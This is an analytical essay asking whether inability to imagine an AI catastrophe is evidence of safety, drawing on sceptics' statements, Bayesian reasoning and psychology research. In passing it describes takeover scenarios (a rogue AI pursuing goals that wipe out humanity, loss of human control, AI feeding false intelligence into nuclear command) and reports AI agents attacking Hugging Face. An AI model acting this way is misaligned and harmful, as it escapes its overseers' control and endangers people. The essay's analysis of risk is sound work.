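# Is Being Unable to Imagine an AI Catastrophe Evidence of Safety?

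## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Some people who build artificial intelligence, and some who study it, think it could one day kill or permanently disempower humanity. A common reply is that nobody can explain how. The argument from failure of imagination goes further, concluding that because nobody can describe a route to catastrophe, there is little or no risk of one. A route here is a sequence of causes that leads from an AI system to a stated harm and is specific enough for a critic to question each step. A story in which an AI system gets past particular checks to obtain a particular pathogen from a particular kind of laboratory is a route even if every step is wrong, while "the machines turn on us" is too vague to be one.

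### Andrew Ng

Andrew Ng is the clearest example, because he has made the argument in public for about a decade and explained his reasoning. He taught AI at Stanford, helped start Google Brain (Google's deep-learning research group) and co-founded the online course company Coursera. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from his years at the Chinese search company Baidu (2014 to 2017), he said he saw no "realistic path from the stuff we work on today" to software that turns evil. He compared working on the problem to working on overpopulation on Mars, which might be pressing in a few hundred years but isn't productive to work on now. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. By "today" he meant the mid-2010s, so his remark is not evidence about the safety of anything engineers have built since.

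In late May 2023, AI scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ng replied the following week in his June 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*. He wrote "I don't get it" and said he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He did list bias, unfairness, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power as real risks. He also promised to question people who took the extinction risk seriously and to report their answers.

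In October 2023, Andrew Ng published *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* in the Halloween issue of his company's newsletter (The Batch, 2023). The people he had sought out worried that a bad actor might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system might inadvertently drive humans extinct, as humans have done to other species without noticing. Ng found these concerns "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He thought they amounted to "it could happen", and that he could no more disprove them than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

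Two months later, in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* that he gave to a US Senate forum in December 2023, he repeated that he saw no "plausible path" to extinction. Then, in the same document, he wrote one out. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (Ng's estimate: less than 1 in 1,000). The other leading AI systems fail to notice it or to stop it (less than 1 in 100). The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons (less than 1 in 100). Multiplied together:

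1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

That is his figure for the next hundred years.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, so it would be unfair to hold him to the exact figures. But it makes clear that by "no path" he means no path he finds at all likely, since he describes one himself and judges it improbable on the basis of three guesses of his own. Multiplying those guesses works only if each figure is the chance of that step *given* the steps before it. If the leading AI systems share a flaw because their developers trained them in similar ways, the chance that the others fail to stop the rogue one could be much higher than 1 in 100. Ng did not treat the matter as settled, and he asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to draw up a comprehensive list of risks, lay out the steps to each and estimate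 their odds.

Ng's tone was sharper by 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It was seen more than 150 million times. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng told Bloomberg TV on 17 September that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He accepted in the same interview that AI brings real risks, including to cybersecurity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that in October he told an audience in New Delhi that it was "ridiculous" for a business to say it could wipe out humanity, "because technology just doesn't work that way".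 It also reports his response to an alarming incident that summer, in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face. He saw "engineering problems to be solved", and compared this to how engineers made aeroplanes safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults.

The aviation comparison is a separate argument because it does not depend on whether anyone can name a route to catastrophe. It holds for failures that leave someone alive to fix the problem. Ng's other theme, that companies talk up the danger to win publicity, investors and helpful regulation, is also separate. A bad motive is a reason to discount what a person reports, but it has no bearing on whether a route exists. Ng also wrote in October 2023 that he did not doubt the sincerity of many who worry.

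### Gary Marcus and the sceptics of 2026

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is harder to classify because he is also a loud critic of the AI companies. He told the news agency AFP in June 2023 that he was not much concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Jammot, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, 2023). He did worry that people were building AI systems without very good control over them, according to the version the Taipei Times (2023) printed the next day.

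Concrete scenarios then appeared in 2025. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of an AI takeover. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, Marcus wrote that it was very effective as fiction and "crafted to look like science". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus advised, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

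By 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's post, Marcus was less patient. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) granted that superintelligence will presumably exist eventually, but argued that someone still has to explain how superintelligence plus a motive would lead to the annihilation of the whole species. He had "never, ever seen anyone from that world" do this with "nuance and sophistication". The Yudkowsky and Soares book was the best attempt he knew, but he found its explanation of this step weak. His complaint in 2023 was that there were no concrete scenarios to assess, whereas he now thinks the available ones are bad. This position is better because it engages with particular routes to extinction, but its strength depends on his objections to each of them.

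Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and put the chance of an AI doomsday at "0%", as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* on 21 September. A failed search for a route to catastrophe could not support a figure of exactly zero. According to Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, one contributor to *MIT Technology Review* was more careful that month and saw no realistic pathway grounded in present-day AI capabilities. Ng said nearly the same at Baidu, and also limited his claim to the present. Some sceptics do not use the argument at all. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (7 October 2026), Ball's real objection is to "the framing", because the AI industry, in his view, has set the terms of the debate and journalists have let it.

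### What a route has to explain

"I don't see how" can express two different doubts. One is about capability, meaning what an AI system can do when someone uses or tests it well, whether or not anyone intended it to have that ability. The other is about misaligned goals, meaning aims the system pursues that its developers did not want it to have. A system can have such goals without malice. In Ng's own example, people ask a system to reduce carbon emissions, and it chooses to do so by removing the people.

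The author of *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, calls the two camps "how-skeptics" and "why-skeptics", and cites a British poll in which they were about equally large. Among respondents who put the risk to humanity's existence from AI below 1 per cent, 34 per cent did not believe AI would be able to defeat humanity and 35 per cent did not believe it would want to. (A larger group, 61 per cent, expected something else to destroy civilisation first.)

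A full account of how AI could cause extinction has to explain how the AI would be able to do it, why it would do it, and why nobody would prevent it. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, identifies all three parts in the premises Yudkowsky and Soares state: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to stop this will fail. Ng's three steps cover the same subjects. The two sides agree quite closely about what would have to happen, but their estimates of the odds differ by a factor of millions.

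### Which catastrophe?

They also need to mean the same outcome, and people in this debate often don't. Mass death is the mildest outcome at issue. COVID-19, for example, killed millions of people, under 1 percent of humanity, and governments, banks and power grids kept working. Civilisational-scale harm, or collapse, destroys or permanently disables the institutions and systems on which most people depend. Extinction is the extreme case of collapse, and Soares uses the word strictly. "It really is about literally everyone on the planet dying," he told Scripps News in September 2026 for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

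Permanent loss of human control is a different outcome again, in which people can no longer stop, correct or redirect the AI systems that shape their future. Everyone might still be alive on the day it happens. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, distinguished loss of control from mass death in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and if that happens, "then most people could die". He presents death as a possible result of losing control, and for most people rather than everyone. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks that humanity could lose its power either quickly, to a rogue AI, or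 gradually.

Nuclear war shows why the distinction between extinction and the collapse of civilisation matters. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whose ranking of doomsday scenarios appears in The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* (September 2026), considers the possibility that AI sets off a nuclear war by getting into command systems or feeding false intelligence to the people who run them. He thinks today's arsenals could kill roughly half of humanity, mostly through nuclear winter and famine. On Walsh's figure, a sceptic who concludes that this route would not cause extinction is right, because about four billion of the world's 8.3 billion people would survive. But harvests and trade would fail across much of the world, and probably many states would too. The sceptic would be badly mistaken to conclude that civilisation was also safe from this route, and could not discover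 that mistake from the finding about extinction alone.

Archer (2026), in the subtitle of *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, a layman's sceptical essay of 20 September, distinguishes ending civilisation from wiping out every human being. Ng's Senate estimate of one in ten million is for extinction. He gives the last step such a low probability partly because, he says, killing every human within a century probably means making the Earth uninhabitable. Anything that kills everyone also ends civilisation, so collapse is at least as likely as extinction and may be far more likely. Ng's estimate therefore sets no upper limit on the chance of collapse.

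### Three versions of the argument

Sceptics tend to conflate three claims. Ng included elements of each in his October 2023 letter and the one before it. He could not see a route to catastrophe himself, he had asked others and heard nothing convincing, and he declined to prove a negative.

"I cannot think of a route" is evidence of safety only if the speaker would probably have thought of a route if there were one. For most of us that is plainly false. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (September 2026), a sceptical writer who admits to being no expert asked an AI system how AI could plausibly cause human extinction, and got several ideas that seemed "scarily plausible". The chatbot's list is no evidence that any of them would work, but it does show that the writer's earlier failure to think of a route was weak evidence that none existed. Experts are more likely to think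 of one, but only within their own field. Marcus complains that people at the AI companies have no evident grasp of how the world works beyond their technical field, or of how wars go. If that is a reason to distrust the routes they propose, it is equally a reason to distrust an AI researcher's failure to think of one, since any route to mass death would involve biology, logistics or military command.

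"Competent people searched and found none" is a much more serious claim. It requires a search that would probably have found something if there were anything to find, and a conclusion limited to what the searchers covered. Ng's interviews tested what a number of worried people could tell him, not what could happen. Coxon has since conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", as Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reported in September 2026. A stronger example comes from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, whose researchers examined nuclear war and engineered pathogens, among other candidates. One of them, Vermeer, concluded in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (May 2025) that extinction would not be easy to bring about. According to Gulf News, the researchers judged that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", but that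 this could change if militaries built AI into the decision chain. We can calculate how far a good search should lower the probability of a route that nobody has found, but the result depends heavily on the search.

In the remaining version, anyone who warns of a catastrophe must describe how it would happen, and the risk counts as zero until they do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, comes closest to this position. She told Scripps News that scientific claims need falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". The argument has to justify both placing the burden of proof on the person who warns and treating an undescribed risk as zero rather than unknown. Khlaaf's remark gives some support to the first step but none to the second, because a claim that nobody can yet test may still be true. A critic can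 also object that a warning is vague without concluding that there is no risk. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faulted Coxon's post as vague, "with no proof" and no specific examples that regulators could act on, but still called the issue "incredibly serious".

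## What does failing to find a route tell us?

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. The argument from failure of imagination has exactly this form. Philosophers since John Locke have called such arguments fallacious, but plenty of good reasoning has the same form, so classifying the argument this way does little to show whether it is a good one.

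### Good and bad arguments from ignorance

The textbook example of a bad argument from ignorance is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares it with an inference that medicine depends on, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. The strength of that inference depends on the testing. The same words make a strong argument if doctors gave the drug to ten thousand people and followed them for years, and a worthless one if nobody has looked for side effects.

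The philosopher Douglas Walton did much to rehabilitate such arguments. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, Walton (1995) separated the respectable uses from the fallacious ones, which include arguments made in the Salem witch trials. One of his everyday examples is a railway timetable. If the timetable doesn't list Hatfield as a stop for the 13:00 from London King's Cross to Newcastle, we can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because whoever compiled the timetable knew all the stops and meant to list them. Philosophers call this property epistemic closure, and *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* gives the principle as "if p were true, then p would be known to be true" (though it also argues that some arguments from ignorance are cogent without it). Nobody has a similarly complete list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

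*Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) contrasts Walton with Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who insist that the argument from ignorance is a fallacy. They judge arguments by the rules of a fair discussion, which require anyone who makes a claim to defend it when challenged. This requirement concerns who owes whom an explanation, which is a separate dispute. But Hahn and colleagues point out that rules of discussion cannot explain why two arguments from ignorance in the same kind of discussion differ in strength.

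Hahn and Oaksford's own explanation is Bayesian. It treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them according to how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) attributes the weakness of the ghost argument to its content, because our tests could hardly detect a ghost and we think ghosts very unlikely to begin with. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) describes the textbook cases as "not unsound but simply weak".

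Ordinary people seem to reason in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, and asked how convinced a character should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Arguments for a positive claim averaged 4.53 and arguments for a negative one 4.27, while changing the source from unreliable to reliable raised the average from 3.21 to 5.58. This cannot by itself show that people are right to reason this way, but it fits the view that the quality of the source matters much more than the form of the argument.

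The ghost argument also differs from the drug argument because it infers that something exists from the lack of a disproof. Its counterpart in the AI debate is "AI will kill us, because nobody has proven that it won't". This kind of reasoning can also be sound. In an example from the same paper, you ask whether Smith is coming to the staff picnic and learn that he hasn't said he isn't. If everybody has replied, you can conclude that he is coming, but if nobody has replied yet, you can conclude almost nothing. Similarly, the lack of a proof that AI is safe would be alarming only if somebody would probably have found one by now if AI were safe. That seems doubtful for a technology that changes every few months.

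### How much a failed search should count

Let d be the detection probability, the chance that a given search would find a workable route if one existed. A route can be specific without being workable, but we assume for now that the search never reports an unworkable one.

If 100 of 1,000 technologies that look alike beforehand have a workable route to catastrophe, the prior probability of a route is 10 per cent. A search with d = 0.9 finds the route in 90 of those 100 cases and misses it in the other 10. It also finds nothing in the 900 cases without a route. The search therefore fails 910 times, and a route exists in 10 of those cases. The posterior probability of a route after a failed search is 10/910, or about 1.1 per cent.

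Bayes' theorem gives the general formula. If p is the prior probability that a workable route exists, then

P(route | none found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

It is simpler in odds, meaning the probability that a route exists divided by the probability that none does:

odds after the failed search = odds before × (1 − d)

A prior of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. With d = 0.5, the odds become 0.5 to 9, or about 5.3 per cent. With d = 0.05, they become 0.95 to 9, or about 9.5 per cent, so the search barely changes the probability.

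| Prior probability of a route | After failure, d = 0.9 | After failure, d = 0.5 | After failure, d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 49% |

Under these assumptions a failed search always counts for something, unless d is exactly zero. Bertrand Russell's teapot is the limiting case: if a china teapot orbits the Sun and is too small for any telescope, astronomers will see no teapot whether it is there or not, and their seeing none should change nobody's mind. The popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is correct about the teapot and wrong about most other things. But "some evidence" may be very little. A sceptic who says "we looked and found nothing" has told us half of what we need, and the other half is how likely the search was to succeed. (How good people are at this kind of search is an empirical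 matter with its own evidence. In some fields d really is high.)

The 10 per cent has to be what one believed *before* the search. If somebody arrived at 10 per cent partly because years had gone by without a convincing route, they have already used that evidence, and multiplying by (1 − d) would count it twice.

### Many routes and shared blind spots

A failed search for routes to catastrophe is stronger evidence against there being many routes than against there being one, if each route is equally easy to find. Suppose a search has a 0.2 probability of finding each workable route, independently of the others. If there are ten routes, the chance that it misses them all is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Finding none should therefore lower a 10 per cent prior that there are ten routes, rather than none, to about 1.2 per cent. If the prior were for one route rather than none, it would fall only to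 about 8.2 per cent. Anyone who tells the sceptic that failing to find a route means little because there must be many must therefore either give the failed search more weight or explain why every route is so hard to find.

They may well have an explanation, because the calculation depends on the word "independently". All ten routes might turn on the same piece of biology, which none of the searchers knows, or on an AI capability that nobody has yet observed. Say there is an even chance that the searchers have this blind spot and will miss everything, and that if they don't have it they find each route with probability 0.4. Each route still has a 0.2 chance of discovery, exactly as before. But the chance of missing all ten is now

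0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6^10 ≈ 0.503

and the posterior is about 5.3 per cent instead of 1.2.

The same thing happens when we count searchers instead of routes. If a route exists and ten independent teams each have an even chance of finding it, they will all miss it about once in a thousand times. If all ten failed, a 10 per cent prior that a route exists would therefore drop to about 0.01 per cent. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that the route is of a kind no team would consider, the chance that they all miss it can't fall below 0.3, however many teams search, and the posterior can't fall below about 3.2 per cent. A long list of AI researchers who can't think of a route is therefore much weaker evidence than its length suggests if they have had similar training and read the same papers. Adding one epidemiologist or military planner might improve the search more than adding another fifty such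 researchers.

### Searchers who report false routes

So far the search has never reported a route that wouldn't work, which is plainly not true of people who write about AI. Let f be the chance that a search reports a workable route when there is none. Failure now multiplies the odds by

(1 − d) / (1 − f)

instead of (1 − d). With d = 0.5 and f = 0.3, a prior of 10 per cent falls to 7.4 per cent after a failed search, where before it fell to 5.3. Searchers who are prone to false alarms would often have reported something even in a safe world, so their coming back with nothing is weaker evidence that the world is safe. If f equals d, the failure is worth nothing at all. If f were larger than d, a failed search would be slight evidence *of* danger. That sounds perverse, but it could happen with searchers who readily invent stories about harmless technologies and overlook the subtle faults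 of dangerous ones.

If a search can turn up false routes, finding a route no longer proves that a real one exists. It multiplies the odds by d/f, which with the same numbers raises a probability of 10 per cent to only about 16 per cent. The chatbot that alarmed the writer for The American Conservative would probably list dangers for almost any technology, in which case f is close to d and its list for AI is almost no evidence either way.

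A lower f usually comes with a lower d. In medical testing, as Hahn and colleagues note, this trade-off depends on where the tester sets the criterion for a positive result. A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. People also apply a criterion when they judge proposed routes to catastrophe. Marcus wants nuance and sophistication, and Ng objected to vague concerns. Those standards are reasonable and will exclude many bad stories, but they will also exclude any real route whose advocates cannot yet fill in every step. A critic who would reject every route anyone could put to him will never accept a false one, but his d is zero, so we learn nothing about AI from his remaining unconvinced. It is worth asking sceptics what sort of account *would* have persuaded them, and asking the worried whether there is any technology they couldn't tell a frightening story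 about.

### "I see none, so there is none"

Philosophers of religion have argued about this kind of inference for more than forty years. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that suffers terribly in a forest fire, with nobody there to see it. He could find no good that would justify God in allowing the suffering and concluded that there probably was none.

Stephen Wykstra answered that Rowe's failure to see such a good did not entitle him to say that there appears to be none. In *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, Wykstra (1984) proposed a test called CORNEA, the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access. Someone who sees no X may claim "it appears that there is no X" only if it is reasonable for her to believe that the situation would probably look detectably different to her if there were an X. *Evidential Arguments from Evil* quotes a version in which the justifying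 good must be "seeable". Wykstra gives the example of a doctor who looks at a syringe needle and sees no HIV on it. However carefully she looks, she is not entitled to say that the needle appears to be free of the virus.

If X is a workable route, Wykstra's test is close to the rule about d, but it adds a threshold. "Would probably look different" means, roughly, that d is above one half. Below that, Wykstra holds that the sceptic can't say "there appears to be no route", while a Bayesian still lowers the probability of a route a little. Passing the test doesn't make a route unlikely, because it is only a necessary condition. Someone who starts out 90 per cent confident that a route exists, and learns that a search with d = 0.6 has failed, should still think a route 78 per cent likely.

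*Cornea and Inductive Evidence* (2009) objects that the condition is too strong, because a great deal of good inductive evidence would fail it. Someone who posts a letter can reasonably believe that it will arrive, even though the postbox would look the same if the letter were going to go astray. Her confidence comes from all the letters that arrived before, which set the prior, and the look of the postbox adds nothing to it. An AI sceptic may be in a similar position. If his real reason for calm is that people have feared many technologies and survived them all, Wykstra's condition doesn't count against that reason, and he would do better to give it than to talk about what he can't imagine.

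The parallel also creates a problem for people who expect an AI catastrophe. Wykstra protects belief in God by arguing that humans can't see God's reasons, and one can protect belief in an AI catastrophe by arguing that humans can't foresee a superintelligence's methods. If that is right, d is close to zero, and failing to find a route barely counts against the belief, however thorough the search. But anyone who holds the belief then needs some other ground for predicting a catastrophe.

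### The no alternatives argument

In physics a failed search has sometimes been a good guide. From the 1980s particle physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles come to have mass, largely because they thought that no other kind of theory could account for the data. Experimenters at CERN found the Higgs particle in 2012. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked when a failure to find rival theories supports the theory that scientists already have, and proved that it does so under five conditions. They wrote about theories, but the conditions carry over if we read "workable routes" for "rival theories", and "safety" for the theory's agreement with all past and future observations:

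1. Once we know how many workable routes there are, learning that a search failed tells us nothing more about safety.
2. How hard the search is does not depend on how many routes there are.
3. More routes never make failure more likely, and a harder search never makes it less likely.
4. More routes never make safety more likely.
5. There are two numbers of routes, both of which we consider possible, such that the larger one makes safety less likely and also, at some level of difficulty, makes failure less likely.

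Given these conditions, a failed search raises the probability of safety. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the original proof begs the question, because it cannot convince anyone who doesn't already accept that such evidence can support a theory. The version about routes has a similar problem, because its fifth condition assumes that the search had some chance of succeeding, and anyone who thinks human searchers have no chance will reject that condition.

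The theorem also shows only the direction in which a failed search should move our confidence, not how far. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that failure supports the idea that there are few rivals, but may lend more support to the idea that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Suppose two people both think it equally likely that a search for routes was good (d = 0.9) or poor (d = 0.05). One starts out 10 per cent confident that a route exists and the other 90 per cent. The search fails. The first person drops to 5.5 per cent and hardly changes her opinion of the search. The second drops only to 83 per cent, and her confidence that the search was poor rises from 50 to 83 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, which may be one reason why failed searches end so few arguments about AI.

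The second condition looks doubtful for AI, because a more capable system might have more routes open to it, and those routes might also be harder for people to foresee. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singled out the corresponding assumption about scientific theories and proved a more general theorem. When the condition fails, a failed search for routes still makes safety more likely, so long as nobody reports false routes, but it can also raise the chance of many subtle routes. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of no route, a 20 per cent chance of one easy route that a search would miss 10 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent chance of many subtle routes that it would miss 95 per cent of the time. After a failed search, the chance of no route rises to 74 per cent and the chance of one easy route falls to 2.5 per cent, but the chance of many subtle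 routes rises to about 23 per cent.

Putting real numbers into such a calculation requires prior probabilities. Tushar Menon argued that the no alternatives argument matters only if one tunes these implausibly, and *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues had suggested basing the priors on the record of similar theories that experiments later confirmed, and they concede that philosophy has no such record. Forecasts of AI catastrophe don't have one either, because nobody has ever searched for routes from a superintelligence to catastrophe and afterwards learned what the search had missed.

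### Drawing a blank and ruling something out

Someone who says "I can't conceive of how AI could kill everyone" may have tried and failed to imagine a route, or she may have found a reason why no route could work. David Chalmers, drawing on Stephen Yablo's account of imagination, distinguishes two kinds of conceivability. A claim is *positively* conceivable if we can imagine a particular situation in which, on reflection, it would be true. It is *negatively* conceivable if we can't rule it out by reasoning. A complicated mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted may be only negatively conceivable. Mathematicians can't picture what would make it true, but they can't exclude it either, and it may very well be true. Someone who has only tried and failed to imagine a route to an AI catastrophe likewise hasn't ruled one out.

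Ruling something out takes an argument. Toby Walsh's estimate of how many people today's nuclear arsenals could kill provides one against extinction by nuclear war alone, and it doesn't depend on what anyone can imagine. When Ng told his audience in New Delhi that technology "just doesn't work that way", he seemed to be ruling something out, but he named no law or limit in that remark that would justify it.

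Murphy argues in *Reliability Connections Between Conceivability and Inconceivability* that even if conceiving of something is a reliable guide to what is possible, it does not follow that failing to conceive of it is a reliable guide to what is impossible. For example, an engineer whose designs always work hasn't shown that the things she can't design are impossible to build.

People who describe how an AI catastrophe could happen should be just as careful, because we can imagine many things that could never happen. We can easily imagine an object travelling at more than a billion metres per second, but the laws of physics forbid it. Similarly, if we can picture every step of an AI takeover, that does not show that physics, or the world's supply of laboratories and factories, would allow it.

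## How good are people at foreseeing routes to disaster?

Under the (1 − d) rule, how strongly a failed search suggests safety depends on the searchers' chance of finding a route that exists. Nobody has measured that chance for AI catastrophes, but there is evidence from other fields. Psychologists have tested how people judge events that they find hard or easy to picture, engineers have compared safety reviews with lists of known hazards, and the history of technology includes dangers that experts missed and predicted dangers that never happened.

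### Gaps that people don't notice

Engineers often analyse a dangerous system with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into the events that could cause it. The analyst can only include causes she has thought of. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when large parts of a tree are missing, using the familiar example of a car that won't start.

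They asked students to say how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch, and how many from "all other problems". One group of 93 saw a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief). Two smaller groups, of 29 and 26, saw trees with three of those branches removed. They told all the students that the named categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

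If people had fully allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved the whole share of those branches into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report how much they actually moved, along with the results from a group of professional mechanics:

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share if fully allowed for |
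|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6 per cent to "other". Pruning the tree should have raised that share by about 38 points, and it rose by about 16. For students with the same pruned tree, it should have risen by 39 points and rose by only 6. There were only 29 mechanics, so the difference could be partly luck. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely.

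In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the overall chance of the car failing to start was lower. This is about as close as laboratory research has come to the argument from failure of imagination, because hiding some of the routes to an outcome made the outcome itself seem less likely.

Only part of this is a failure of imagination. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which heading a cause belongs under, and that they trust whoever drew the tree. They concluded that the first is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, but that ambiguous headings add to the problem. For example, someone whose tree has no ignition branch might reasonably count a worn spark plug as engine trouble.

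These experiments also don't measure d. A mechanic asked to write down the missing causes would probably have thought of the ignition within seconds. Without that prompt, he didn't allow enough for what the list left out. So a searcher's feeling that she has covered everything is weak evidence that she has.

People are also far too confident in their answers. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73 per cent of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90 per cent of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. In another study, seven internationally known engineers estimated the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges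 did. If each range had really had a 50 per cent chance, and the errors were independent, the probability of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

### Judging by what we can picture

In 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a mental shortcut they called the "simulation heuristic". We imagine how a situation might unfold and judge an outcome likely if it is easy to reach. This is closely related to the availability heuristic, in which we judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Both belong to what Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, calls intuitions, thoughts that come quickly and without much reflection. These shortcuts often work, because common events are usually easier to imagine than rare ones. They fail when an event is hard to picture for reasons unrelated to its probability.

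Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues created this situation in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, first published in 1985. They told students at Arizona State University about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read that it caused muscle aches, headaches and low energy. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Some in each group just judged how likely they were to catch it, while the rest tried to imagine having it before judging.

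Students who imagined the aches and headaches thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. When the symptoms included the inflamed liver, students who tried to imagine the illness thought they were *less* likely to catch it than those who hadn't tried. Trying to imagine the illness taught them nothing about how it spread and had no chance of detecting whether they would catch it, so d was zero and their estimates should not have changed.

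Something similar happens with real hazards. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains in 1962 and blamed much of the difficulty in improving flood control on an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Managers seemed to treat the losses from recent floods as the most they needed to worry about.

Young children often say that unlikely events are impossible. In *Improbable or impossible?*, Shtulman and Carey (2007) asked 48 children aged 4 to 8, and 16 adults, whether various extraordinary events could happen in real life. The children correctly rejected the impossible events, but they also often rejected events that the adults judged merely improbable. *Denying the possible*, a research review by Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), gives the examples of having a pet zebra and drinking onion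 juice. Many other researchers have since replicated the finding, including with children in China and Iran.

One explanation is that the children try to imagine how somebody could end up drinking onion juice, can't, and conclude that nobody could. That would be a pure case of arguing from failure of imagination. Adults may instead ask whether anything would *prevent* the event, and rule it out only if something would. But Goulding and colleagues say that no theory yet decisively explains the children's answers. Children may be looking for a similar event that they already know about, or confusing what can't happen with what shouldn't. They also know that some improbable events are possible, such as drawing the only red marble from a bag that also holds ten blue ones. Even toddlers seem to distinguish improbable events from impossible ones at some level. *Young children distinguish the impossible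 from the merely improbable* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2024) reports that what 2- and 3-year-olds learned after watching an event depended on which kind it was.

The theory about similar events may matter more for adults. Most people agree that somebody could live to 120 and deny that anybody could live to 200, though few could name the biology that would prevent it. Goulding and colleagues suggest that people compare each age with the oldest ages they have heard of. This is a sensible way to judge lifespans, because there have been billions of them. It is much less useful for judging unprecedented events, because it counts against all of them, including the ones that later happen.

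### Stories that are too easy to believe

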